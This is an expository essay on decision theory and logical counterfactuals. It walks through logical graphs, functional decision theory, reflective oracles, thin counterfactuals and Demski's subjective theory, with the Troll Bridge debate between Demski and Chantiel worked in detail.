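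### Setting the output of an algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein adapt Pearl's method for physical causes to logical facts. A physical graph has a node for the agent's action. Their *logical graph* adds a node, A(), for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to whatever depends on that output. To evaluate an action, the agent sets A() to that action, as Pearl's method does with a physical action node, and follows the arrows from A() to work out the effects.

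The graph may contain nodes with unknown values that affect the outcome but don't depend on the agent. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett has the agent work out the outcome for each value such a node might have, then average the results using its prior probabilities.

The smallest interesting example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of the agent. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let A be the agent's action, O the opponent's action and U the agent's utility.

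```
physical graph            logical graph

  A       O                    A()
   \     /                    /   \
    \   /                    A     O
      U                       \   /
                                U
```

In the physical graph, changing A does not change O. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects, as it did when it replaced only the calls to its own program. In the logical graph, setting A() to "cooperate" changes both actions and yields 2, while setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

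Now suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein add a node for a random source and draw arrows to O from both this node and A(). Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent copies the agent with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better only when m is above 75%.

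| What depends on A() | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| only the agent's own action | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| also an exact copy | 2 | 1 |
| also an opponent that copies 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| also an opponent that copies 70% of the time | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The agent uses the same method in every row, and its action depends on the graph. Suppose an opponent has matched the agent in 80% of past games. The same record could come from a noisy copy of the agent's algorithm, in which case the third row applies, or from an unrelated program that happened to agree that often, in which case the first row applies.

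Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that they have no general rule for drawing the graph. Finding every exact copy of itself would not be enough for an agent, because the 80% opponent isn't an exact copy. They also don't explain how a change to one logical fact affects others, such as the output of a program that correlates with the agent's without referring to it. They ask "Which laws of logic, precisely, are violated" if an algorithm outputs something it cannot output.

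Because of this gap, two designers can both use the method of Soares and Fallenstein on the bridge problem and get different values for crossing. Let q be the agent's probability that PA is inconsistent. One designer might draw an arrow from PA's theorems to A(), because the agent's choice depends on what it can prove. Setting A() to "cross" then leaves q unchanged, and crossing is worth 10 − 20q. Another designer might let the new value of A() spread to everything that PA can derive from it. PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so crossing is then worth −10.

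### Functional decision theory and its missing rule

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a decision theory, FDT, on this kind of graph. An agent using FDT asks which output of its own decision function would have the best results. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that FDT behaves just like CDT unless the graph also has arrows from that function to something other than the agent's action.

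Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a criterion for some of these arrows. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If both are pink, their colours don't depend on each other, since a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. By this criterion, an exact copy of the agent depends on the agent's decision function, but a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer does not.

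The criterion defines what an arrow means but doesn't give the agent a way to find the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent gets the dependencies right. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's "main drawback" compared with CDT, but regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of this skill, since it can limit itself to questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change.

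Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, for example that there is a largest prime, but they accept everything that follows, including contradictions, which is how they refute the supposition. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, a false one would imply anything. One of Schwarz's examples is a box that contains a round square.

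An FDT agent therefore has to block some valid inferences. As Schwarz observes, the agent presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing that its function has a different output, even though the axioms refute that supposition. Its credences then violate the laws of probability. For an agent at Troll Bridge, this is more a drawback to accept than a reason to reject FDT, because such an agent could cross only if its expectations differed from what it can prove.

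Schwarz's most useful question for drawing the graph is whether supposing a different output in one problem changes FDT's output in others. Say FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If supposing that it outputs A in the first means it no longer outputs B′ in the second, the agent may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

He gives the example of a person deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the person's life miserable, but that would still be better than never having existed. The person has reason to believe that their father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If the father's decision depends on the same output, then supposing "no children" makes it likely that the person was never born, so FDT recommends having children. If the father's decision doesn't depend on it, FDT recommends not having them.

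A commenter on the post replied that the father cannot have faced the same choice, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way, so the two decisions aren't connected. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that there was reason to believe the choices were the same. He was willing to be corrected, but wanted a proper application of FDT rather than "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". The two sides disagree about a single arrow, and FDT provides no calculation that would settle the disagreement. Schwarz calls the theory "still only a sketch" for this sort of reason.

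Another commenter described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that decide every control movement by majority vote. If an autopilot treats the other two votes as fixed, its own vote almost never makes a difference, so it has no basis for choosing. It therefore needs arrows from its algorithm to the other two autopilots. But the same algorithm also ran a moment ago, in nearly the same circumstances. If supposing a different output now also changes the algorithm's past outputs, the supposed history contradicts the instrument readings, and the commenter expected the plane to crash. Schwarz did not see why it would, though he agreed that the past votes would presumably have been different.

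One could keep the past unchanged by holding fixed the algorithm's output for every input except the present one. But if each autopilot had its own sensors, with slightly different readings, this rule would also hold the other two autopilots' outputs fixed. So a designer has to decide which inputs are similar enough for their outputs to change together.

Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because a predictor has studied the agent's actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the new one. The same problem arises with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since imagining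 that the agent runs a different program leaves open whether its copy runs it too.

### Jumping off a roof

Ordinary counterfactuals, whose suppositions are logically possible, have a similar problem. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, takes an example from Frank Jackson in which two people stand on top of a building with no safety net below. One says that if the other jumped, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net and he would live. Neither seems to have said anything false, yet the two conditionals appear to contradict each other.

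On Gallow's diagnosis, the speakers hold different facts fixed. The person who predicts death keeps the absence of a net and asks what the jump would cause. The person who predicts survival keeps his own sound mind and asks what must have been the case for him to jump. (Jackson thought instead that the second speaker had confused two kinds of conditional, and that his claim is false if we read it as a counterfactual.)

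The agent at Troll Bridge reasons like the person who imagines a net. It keeps its own program fixed and asks what must have led that program to cross. Someone who expects 10 from crossing instead keeps the consistency of PA fixed. Barnett sees the whole dispute between CDT, EDT and FDT as one about which facts to hold fixed.

Someone deciding whether to jump should surely hold fixed the absence of a net. Gallow calls conditionals of this kind *causal counterfactuals*. To evaluate one, we hold fixed everything that the supposed event doesn't causally influence, so we must already know what influences what. Gallow therefore adds conditions that a causal model must meet before anyone may use it. Roughly, its equations must hold in the nearest possible situations for every combination of inputs, and a model with one equation must not leave out any influence between those inputs.

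Schwarz tests these conditions in a separate post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. In his example, you decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. A simple model in which you win if you bet and the coin lands heads implies that you would have won if you had bet. But suppose the person tossing the coin would have tossed it gently with the left hand if you had bet, and in fact tossed it vigorously with the right. Schwarz thinks it is then far from clear that you would have won, because the toss would have been different. He argues that the simple model still meets Gallow's conditions.

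Gallow replied in the comments that it doesn't. In this version, the bet influences the choice of hand, which influences the speed of the toss and so the result. The simple model is incorrect because it omits this influence, which a larger model includes. This is a good answer, but we can give it only after learning about the hands.

### Oracles for programs that predict each other

Somebody has to draw a logical graph, but an agent with a complete and accurate description of its world, including its own behaviour, might seem not to need one. It isn't obvious that such a description can exist, because two programs that simulate each other never finish, and a program that could look up its own output could return the opposite.

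Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid these contradictions with randomness. A *reflective oracle* is a device that any program can consult about any program M and number p. It answers the question "is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" in the following way:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is 1.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is 0.
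- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

M may consult the same oracle. For example, a program can use the oracle to check whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then return 0 if the oracle answers 1 and return 1 if the oracle answers 0. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold the rules allow a random answer.

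Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for every program that halts with probability one and returns 0 or 1. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a definition that also covers programs that may run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle may treat its probability of returning 1 as any fixed value from 0.3 to 0.5.

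No program can compute a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that at least one such oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that converge on its answers. Because some of its answers are random, a reflective oracle provides too little information to replace the halting oracle that the proof-based agents use.

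Fallenstein and colleagues use their oracle to build an agent that follows CDT. They assume that the agent has a function W that gives the outcome of each action, and they require only that W be correct for the action the agent takes. In their example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and W returns those amounts. But a function that returned $0 for action 0 and $15 for action 1 would also meet the requirement, because an agent with that function would take action 1 and receive $15. This is the five-and-ten problem again, and the oracle does not prevent it.

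In games with several players, Fallenstein and colleagues define W by changing one player's action and keeping the other players' programs fixed. They prove that their agents then play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so two copies of this agent defect, as copies did with the physical graph.

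### An agent that chooses its own counterfactuals

In 2018, a forum author proposed an agent that works out its function W for itself. The agent plays in an environment of a particular form:

1. The environment picks a hidden state at random, with every state equally likely.
2. With a small probability ε it also picks an action at random and forces the agent to take it. Otherwise the agent is free to choose.
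3. The environment sends the agent a signal that encodes both the hidden state and the result of step 2. Each combination has its own signal, and the agent doesn't know the code.
4. The agent states an expected utility for every action. If it is free to choose, it takes the action with the highest one.
5. The payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state.

The agent also knows the exact joint probabilities of forced actions, signals, actions taken and payoffs, and uses them as its prior. This prior includes correct probabilities for the agent's own choices. That is circular, because the agent uses the prior to choose, but a reflective oracle guarantees that a consistent solution exists.

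The agent can tell from the signal whether it is free to choose. If it always makes the same choice on a given signal, every other action has probability zero given that signal, so conditioning on any of those actions is undefined. The agent therefore has to learn about them from rounds in which the environment forced them and the hidden state was the same, but it doesn't know which rounds those were.

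For example, let passing always pay 5, and let betting pay 10 in state X and 0 in state Y. The environment forces an action in 2% of rounds, and half of these forced actions are bets. When the agent is free, it sees signal 1 in state X and signal 2 in state Y. When it has to bet, it sees signal 3 in state X and signal 4 in state Y. The agent knows from the prior that forced bets pay 10 after signal 3 and 0 after signal 4. To evaluate a bet after signal 2, it needs to know whether signal 2 indicates the same state as signal 3 or signal 4.

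The author calls a way of matching up the signals a *thin counterfactual*. Given a matching, the agent averages over forced and free rounds that supposedly share a hidden state. Let f be the probability that the environment forces the action, r its average payoff in the matched forced rounds, k the probability that the agent freely chooses it on this signal, and v its average payoff when it does. The counterfactual expectation is then

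C(U | a) = (f × r + (1 − ε) × k × v) / (f + (1 − ε) × k).

Among all possible matchings, the agent adopts the one with which it expects to do best before it sees any signal.

Wrongly matching signal 2 with signal 3 stops being attractive once the agent acts on it. If the agent has never freely bet on signal 2, the wrong matching leads it to expect 10 from doing so. But the prior must be accurate about an agent that acts on this belief. If the agent always bets on signal 2, those bets pay 0, and the formula gives (0.01 × 10 + 0.98 × 0) / 0.99, or about 0.1.

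The author proves a theorem about accuracy:

**Suppose no payoff is larger in size than M and the agent is free to choose. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ε, its expectation for the action it takes is within 4M√ε of the true expected payoff of that action in the hidden state.**

With payoffs of up to 10 and ε = 0.0001, the error is below 0.4 with a probability of at least 99%. With ε = 0.02, the guarantee weakens to an error below 5.7 with a probability of at least 86%. The theorem covers only the action the agent takes, so an agent could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about every alternative, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem was.

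A second theorem is supposed to cover this. It states that the agent's overall expected utility equals the best that any agent could get, so whenever the agent is free, it does as well as if it knew the hidden state. This equality is slightly too strong, because the proof treats the agent's expectation for its chosen action as equal to the true payoff, and the accuracy theorem shows only that the two are close.

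In the betting example, the correct matching gives an average of 7.5 in free rounds. If the agent never bets on signal 2, it expects nearly 10 from the wrong matching and switches to it. If it always bets on signal 2, it expects only 7.45 from the wrong matching and switches back. The only consistent solution is a mixture in which it bets on signal 2 about 1% of the time and loses 5 whenever it does. This lowers its average by about 0.02 per free round. The loss disappears as ε approaches zero, so the theorem holds approximately.

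This small loss again comes from a choice of what to hold fixed. When the agent rates a matching, it asks how well it would do if it used that matching, which is another counterfactual. The author answers that the agent is a program, and programs have their own "thick" notion of counterfactual, since one can run them with a different setting. But the agent varies the matching while holding fixed its prior, which describes how it actually behaves. If it recalculated the prior for each matching, it would see that always betting on signal 2 lowers its average to 5.

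The agent can find its own counterfactuals because the form of the environment settles the question that Soares and Fallenstein left open. The hidden state doesn't depend on the agent's action or on whether the environment forces that action, so the agent holds the state fixed and lets the payoff vary. It then only has to decode the signals. The author had not yet found a way to express the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy in this framework and did not know how the agent would perform in that dilemma.

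The author also says that the framework cannot represent Troll Bridge, because "the action screens off exploration". Given the action and the hidden state, the payoff doesn't depend on whether the environment forced the action, but the troll's response does. Encoding this information in the state doesn't help, because the environment picks the state independently of whether it forces an action.

One could change step 5 so that the payoff also depends on whether the environment forced the action. The author expects the agent to avoid the bridge in that case. With ε still at 2%, the formula gives the same two averages for crossing as the reinforcement learner found, −10 if the agent never crosses freely and 9.8 if it always does. A prior that predicts either behavior can be accurate, so whether the agent crosses depends on which prior it starts with. The agent therefore fails the author's standard,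 which requires it to do well in every consistent solution.

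## Counterfactuals that need not follow proofs

Logical graphs and thin counterfactuals are attempts to find the right answer to what would happen if an agent acted otherwise. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski presents a *subjective theory*, which he credits to Eisenstat, that gives up this aim. Under this theory, an agent's counterfactual beliefs are its own opinions, like its probabilities, and rationality requires only that they be coherent.

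Demski thinks that anyone trying to invent the axioms of probability would have gone wrong by first asking what people ought to believe in each situation. The axioms allow one person to give rain a probability of 20% and another to give it 70%, as long as the first gives no rain 80% and the second gives it 30%. The subjective theory likewise allows a very wide range of counterfactual beliefs, and the aim is to find the few rules that irrational ones break.

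Demski realised that Eisenstat was claiming only that agents need a more general notion than conditional probability, because conditional probabilities can't express the reasoning people find sensible at the bridge.

### A conditional with one axiom

The minimal version of the theory, which Demski calls Permissive CDT, adds a new kind of statement to the agent's language. C(A | B) means "if B were true, A would be true". It is a basic notion, so no ratio of probabilities, graph or proof defines it. It has one axiom:

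**If C(A | B) and B are both true, then A is true.**

Suppose an agent believes that it would get 10 if it crossed. If it crosses and gets −10, the axiom implies that the belief is false. If it stays, nothing it sees can refute the belief. Observation can therefore refute a counterfactual belief only when the belief's condition is true, but the agent can make the condition true if the condition is an action it can take.

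To choose an action, the agent weighs the possible utilities by how likely it thinks each counterfactual is:

C(U | a) = the sum, over possible utilities u, of u × P(C(U = u | a)).

For these weights to add up to one, exactly one of the statements C(U = u | a) must be true for each action. Demski would like to assume something of this kind, but he warns against adding too much ordinary logic. With enough of it, an agent could again derive anything from an action it knows it won't take.

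Consider four agents with definite beliefs about the original bridge, where the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, they fare as follows:

| Believes crossing would yield | Believes staying would yield | Action and result | Belief refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | crosses, gets 10 | none |
| −10 | 0 | stays, gets 0 | none |
| 5 | 0 | crosses, gets 10 | the 5 for crossing |
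| −10 | 5 | stays, gets 0 | the 5 for staying |

The second agent makes the mistake that the theory was supposed to correct, yet it satisfies the axiom. An agent that takes the $5 because it believes the $10 would yield nothing satisfies it too. Demski accepts this. In the comments on his post he says that he is only making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing. If refusing to cross is irrational, there should be a rule that excludes it, and he has no proposal for one. (He also rejects the permissive version as it stands, because someone could exploit its holder with a series of bets.)

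Philosophers often analyse "would" conditionals by ranking possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that many principles about such conditionals correspond to constraints on the ranking. Demski's axiom corresponds to the very weak constraint that no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. But no possible world contains a fixed program with a different output, so on the orthodox account Williamson describes, "if I crossed, I would get 10" and "if I crossed, I would get −10" are both true. On the subjective theory, the agent can accept one of these counterfactuals and reject the other.

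Demski also distinguishes C(A | B) from everyday counterfactuals. He thinks "if it had rained, we would not have come" usually expresses a conditional probability from an earlier state of belief, before the speaker knew they had come. This reading doesn't directly help an agent making a decision. A logically omniscient agent, for example, has no earlier state in which it lacked the proof about the bridge.

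One reader asked why the theory needs a new statement instead of a new kind of probability, a number for how strongly the agent expects A on the supposition that B were true. Demski hadn't drawn a sharp line between the two. He had hoped that the probability of the statement C(A | B) would always equal this number. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made a similar proposal for ordinary conditional probability, and a short calculation seems to refute it. Suppose that some statement "B ⇒ A" always has the probability P(A | B), whatever else the reasoner learns. Then

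- P(A | B) = P(B ⇒ A)
- = P(B ⇒ A | A) × P(A) + P(B ⇒ A | not A) × P(not A)
- = P(A | B and A) × P(A) + P(A | B and not A) × P(not A)
- = 1 × P(A) + 0 × P(not A) = P(A).

Learning B could then never change the probability of A, which is absurd. Demski concedes that his own version of the idea is "possibly deranged, too". But the calculation doesn't carry over directly, because its third line relies on A staying certain when you learn B after learning A. This doesn't hold for counterfactual suppositions, since you may know that you are dry and still expect that you would be wet if you had jumped in the river.

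Permissive CDT has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent takes the action that looks best. It doesn't need the chicken rule because C(A | B) isn't a ratio and stays defined when B has probability zero. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 also needn't change what the agent thinks taking the $10 would yield. The agent can therefore know in advance what it will do and still compare its options.

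### The step that the theory blocks

The new agent's program is short:

```
A():
  if C(U | cross) > C(U | stay):   cross
  otherwise:                       stay
```

We now go through the probabilistic Troll Bridge derivation again with this agent. As before, its probabilities respect logic, and L is the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

1. Suppose that L is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
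3. Because its probabilities respect logic, its conditional expectation for crossing is −10.
4. So the agent didn't cross because crossing looked better than staying. **This no longer follows.**
5. So it crossed for a reason that the troll punishes, and U = −10.

Step 4 was correct for the earlier agent because that agent compared conditional expectations. The new agent compares counterfactual expectations, which a proof of L doesn't have to lower. It may cross because it still expects 10, and the troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. The same change blocks the proof-based derivation, because we can no longer infer from the agent's crossing that PA proved something good about crossing, only that the agent expected something good.

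For example, suppose an agent assigns a 1% probability to PA being inconsistent, and its counterfactual expectations are fixed at 9.8 for crossing and 0 for staying. PA can prove from the agent's code that the agent crosses, so for this agent L is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". As long as PA proves only truths, it can't prove its own inconsistency, so it can't prove L. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, which is also 9.8. The agent crosses and gets 10.

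This agent has the uncertainty that the earlier ones seemed to lack, and its two kinds of expectation agree. They would disagree only if L had a proof. Demski gives a similar example as a proof of concept, but he admits it relies on a coincidence. Nothing in the theory makes the two expectations agree.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that step 4 stays blocked if someone adds axioms. If every proof of "if B, then A" implied C(A | B), the old derivation would work again. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat had already argued against treating a proved implication as a real counterfactual consequence. He thought we should trust our intuition in such cases rather than assume it is unreliable there. Demski leaves open which axioms are compatible with crossing.

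### An agent with any counterfactuals at all

So far the agent has changed while the troll has stayed the same. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Chantiel argued that a new kind of counterfactual doesn't solve anything until someone defines a "bad reason" for crossing. The definition would have to make agents that follow proofs fail without making all other agents fail, and Chantiel couldn't find one.

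If a bad reason is just an irrational one, or the chicken rule, Chantiel thought that even an evidential agent could cross by stopping its reasoning in time. The other definition Chantiel considered was that an agent crosses for a bad reason if the outcome is provably bad although the agent expects a good one, or if the chicken rule makes it cross. Chantiel then wrote down an agent whose counterfactuals could be anything:

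```
A():
  cross_value = expected_utility(counterfactual("A() = cross"))
  stay_value  = expected_utility(counterfactual("A() = stay"))
  if cross_value > stay_value:   cross
  otherwise:                     stay
```

The function `counterfactual` might use a causal graph, a logical graph or C(A | B). The agent may also have a chicken rule. Chantiel assumes only that it expects more than −10 from staying. The argument again leads to L:

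1. Suppose that L is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. If the chicken rule made it cross, the troll blows up the bridge.
3. Otherwise, crossing looked better than staying, so the agent expected more than −10 from it. But PA proves that crossing yields −10, so this is also a bad reason, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if L is provable, L is true. By Löb's theorem, L is provable.

Whatever the function returns, this agent either stays or gets blown up, unless it expects −10 or less from staying. Chantiel considered that expectation silly and thought a troll might also count it as a bad reason.

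The argument is valid, but it hardly depends on the agent. Under the troll's rule, crossing in effect leads to an explosion if PA proves that it does. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that crossing always leads to an explosion, so the rule has the same effect as blowing up the bridge whenever anyone crosses. In the original problem, L was suspicious because the agent could have crossed safely. Here the agent can't, so L is an ordinary fact about the bridge and staying is the right choice.

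The same rule can make any action disastrous. Suppose the troll instead punishes agents for staying whenever PA proves that staying yields −10. Then PA can prove that if "staying yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that staying yields −10, so everyone who stays gets −10, however good their reasons. Because the troll's rule makes the action bad, a proof that the action is bad doesn't show that an agent who takes it reasoned badly.

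### What makes a reason bad

Demski said that the argument confused him at first because he had either forgotten this definition or never considered it. He objected that the definition assumes agents should evaluate actions by what they can prove about them, so the troll will naturally punish agents that don't. He thought the only surprise was that even agents that follow proofs can't cross safely.

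He also kept to his rule that supporters of the theory under attack should agree that the reason is bad. Whether the reason is bad is disputable even for proof-based theories, and he thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against them depends mainly on whether the agent controls the consistency of PA.

As a general definition, he suggested that a reason is bad if the agent's own way of evaluating actions predicts a bad result. He found this ambiguous for the chicken rule. It is also very lenient towards Permissive CDT agents, which always take the action they rate highest and so could cross for a bad reason only if they expected even worse from staying. By this definition, an agent that could see dynamite on the bridge and still expected 10 from crossing would have a good reason to cross.

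Demski later proposed a better test, which is whether the agent would find the feature worrying in a broad range of situations. An agent that acts on proofs would worry about an inconsistent PA in almost any situation, because it couldn't rely on its future self to decide well. The best result it could guarantee would then often be the worst one available. This test isn't specific to the bridge, so the troll can't make a feature pass just by punishing it.

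### The missing provability sign

Chantiel's second argument targeted Demski's own theory. Demski wants counterfactuals to match reality, so an agent that uses them should consider a mismatch bad. Suppose the troll punishes crossings made by the chicken rule and crossings where the agent's counterfactual expectation is wrong. Now suppose that PA proves L and the agent crosses. The agent either used the chicken rule or expected more than −10. Chantiel argued that in the second case its expectation was wrong, so the troll punishes the crossing in both cases. Löb's theorem then gives L as before.

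Demski agreed that this trigger meets his broader test, since an agent that relies on counterfactuals should worry about wrong ones almost anywhere. He also thought the trigger alone shouldn't deter a well-informed agent. If you are very confident that you understand the bridge, you shouldn't mind a troll that punishes people who misunderstand it.

If the proof were correct, he would have to give up his theory or accept that its agents should never cross such a bridge. He said he would be comfortable accepting that, because the proof would show that the bridge really does blow up under these agents. An agent that stayed off the bridge would be reasoning correctly, and one that crossed would have had wrong counterfactuals. In the original problem, by contrast, the agent has a completely correct description of its situation and still seems to mishandle it.

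But Demski found a mistake in the proof. Chantiel assumes that PA *proves* that crossing yields −10. Showing that the agent's expectation is wrong also requires that crossing *does* yield −10, which is what the proof was meant to establish. Chantiel had replaced □L with L without justification.

This gap matters because the troll's rule allows two outcomes when the agent expects 10 and crosses. Either the bridge holds, so the expectation was right and the troll had no reason to act, or it explodes, so the expectation was wrong and the troll followed its rule. Similarly, "this sentence is true" can consistently be called either true or false. One could repair the argument by having the troll act when PA *proves* that the agent's expectation is wrong, but for an agent that expects 10, this is the troll from Chantiel's first argument.

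A reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* made a similar mistake while trying to show that Troll Bridge is nonsense by replacing the explosion with "1 = 2". If the agent crosses and has proved that crossing implies 1 = 2, then PA is inconsistent, so crossing supposedly implies 1 = 2. Demski pointed out that this shows only that 1 = 2 would be *provable*, while applying Löb's theorem requires 1 = 2 itself. The corresponding step is valid in the original problem because the troll causes a real explosion if a contradiction is provable.

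### Acting against a proof

Chantiel conceded the mistake but still worried about what the agent would have to believe. Suppose again that L is provable and that the agent crosses because it expects more than −10. It then believes it will cross, has a proof that crossing yields −10, and still expects something better. Chantiel doubted that such an agent's other counterfactuals could be trusted, since it ignores conclusive evidence against this one.

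We can make this worry more exact with the theory's own axiom. If C(U = 10 | cross) is true and the agent crosses, it gets 10. According to L, it gets −10 if it crosses. So once the agent has a proof of L, it has to treat C(U = 10 | cross) and "the agent crosses" as incompatible, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one:

P(C(U = 10 | cross)) + P(cross) ≤ 1.

Suppose crossing yields either 10 or −10, and staying yields 0. Crossing then looks better only when the first probability is above one half, so the second must be below one half. The agent can therefore cross on this basis only if it thought it would probably stay. An agent that could reliably predict its own choice would have to give up its hope of getting 10, and step 4 of the derivation would follow again.

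A designer can avoid this by fixing the counterfactual expectations by hand, as in the example with 9.8 and 0. But these expectations would break the theory's rules in the imagined case where L is provable. An agent that always revised its counterfactual beliefs to satisfy the axiom might not be able to cross. This depends on how much the agent knows about its own choice when it compares its options, which Demski has not specified.

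Demski replied to Chantiel that acting against the proof is "precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge". Chantiel's own proposals for stopping or rolling back require the same sacrifice. Demski concluded that anyone who won't make it has to accept the agent's refusal to cross the bridge.

He also explained that counterfactuals line up with reality if, when the condition is met, the agent sees the result it predicted. An expectation of 10 that conflicts with a proof could be called logically wrong, but only a crossing could show that it is wrong in reality. Calling it wrong in reality without a crossing assumes that counterfactual situations are real and respect everything the agent can prove, which is the point in dispute.

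On this view, the agent learns its counterfactuals from experience. If it has crossed many similar bridges and got 10 each time, it has good evidence that it would get 10 again. Demski takes such an agent's success as some evidence that counterfactual expectations shouldn't follow proofs. He interprets the five-and-ten problem the same way, because the agent there loses $5 by trusting a valid proof.

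The agent can collect this evidence only by crossing, which the theory doesn't force it to do, though it may choose to cross as an experiment. Suppose it expects to meet the same bridge 99 times, and assigns probability c to crossing always being safe and 1 − c to it always being disastrous. If it crosses once and continues only if it survives, its expected utility is 990c − 10(1 − c), which is positive when c is above 1%. An agent that is certain of an explosion will never cross. Demski hopes to prove that agents of this kind explore enough when they believe that no action is catastrophic, but has not yet done so.

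His last point was that the agent never finds the proof it is supposed to ignore. If it would cross despite a proof of L, the Löbian argument fails and L has no proof. Its counterfactuals could disagree with a proof in an imagined case, but they don't in fact. This is correct for the agent with expectations of 9.8 and 0 on the original bridge, but not for every troll.

### Keeping the troll fixed

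Chantiel had also suggested that the troll might count the mismatch between the agent's expectation and its proof as a bad reason, and blow up the bridge anyway. Demski's post considers a troll like this, which blows up the bridge when the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ.

We can compare three trolls that all punish an agent for crossing by the chicken rule. The first agent bases its expectations on proofs and uses the chicken rule. The second has no chicken rule, and its counterfactual expectations are fixed at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

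| What else the troll punishes | Agent that follows proofs | Agent that expects 10 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | stays, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 |
| crossing when PA proves that crossing is bad | stays, gets 0 | crosses, gets −10 |
| crossing when the two expectations differ | stays, gets 0 | crosses, gets −10 |

In the last row, a proof of L would lower the second agent's conditional expectation to −10 but leave its counterfactual expectation at 10. The two would differ, so the troll would act. L is therefore true if it is provable, so it is provable by Löb's theorem.

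With the first troll, the way an agent evaluates crossing makes a difference of 10, so Chantiel's claim that every agent fails doesn't hold. With the other two, neither agent can cross safely, and the one that follows proofs does better. Demski doesn't consider the third troll a dilemma. It punishes every agent that doesn't decide as an EDT agent does, and an EDT agent doesn't cross, so no agent should cross.

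If we can choose a different troll for each agent, we can easily make an agent fail, but we learn little about its reasoning when it does. The troll in the first row is a weak test too, because it punishes only the chicken rule, so an agent without the rule is safe whatever its reasons for crossing. To test the subjective theory fairly, we need a troll that punishes something the theory's supporters would consider a fault in counterfactual reasoning.

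A reader of Demski's post proposed a variant in which the agent works out its counterfactuals in a separate formal system, X, and takes the action for which X proves the highest utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. Suppose X proves that crossing would yield −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Then X must also have proved that crossing would yield 10 or 0. The reader concluded that X is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge, and Löb's theorem applies within X just as it did within PA. The agent does not cross, because it is certain that crossing would be disastrous.

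This troll doesn't assume that counterfactuals must follow proofs in PA, because anyone who relies on X should agree that an inconsistency in X is bad. Demski's point that the original argument confuses the "if" of logic with the "if" of counterfactuals doesn't help either, because every "if" in the reader's version is already counterfactual.

Demski replied that the argument fails if X is very weak. The argument needs X to be able to reason about its own proofs and combine their conclusions, which a weak enough system can't do. He intends X to be weak because counterfactuals about one's own program may violate logic, so they should obey few rules.

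The reader had anticipated this reply. X would have to lack something that PA has, and if we knew what that was, we could leave it out of the agent's logic and wouldn't need a second system. Demski prefers to keep the full logic for almost everything and reduce only its influence on the choice of action. He conceded that the wrong starting beliefs could still make his agent vulnerable.

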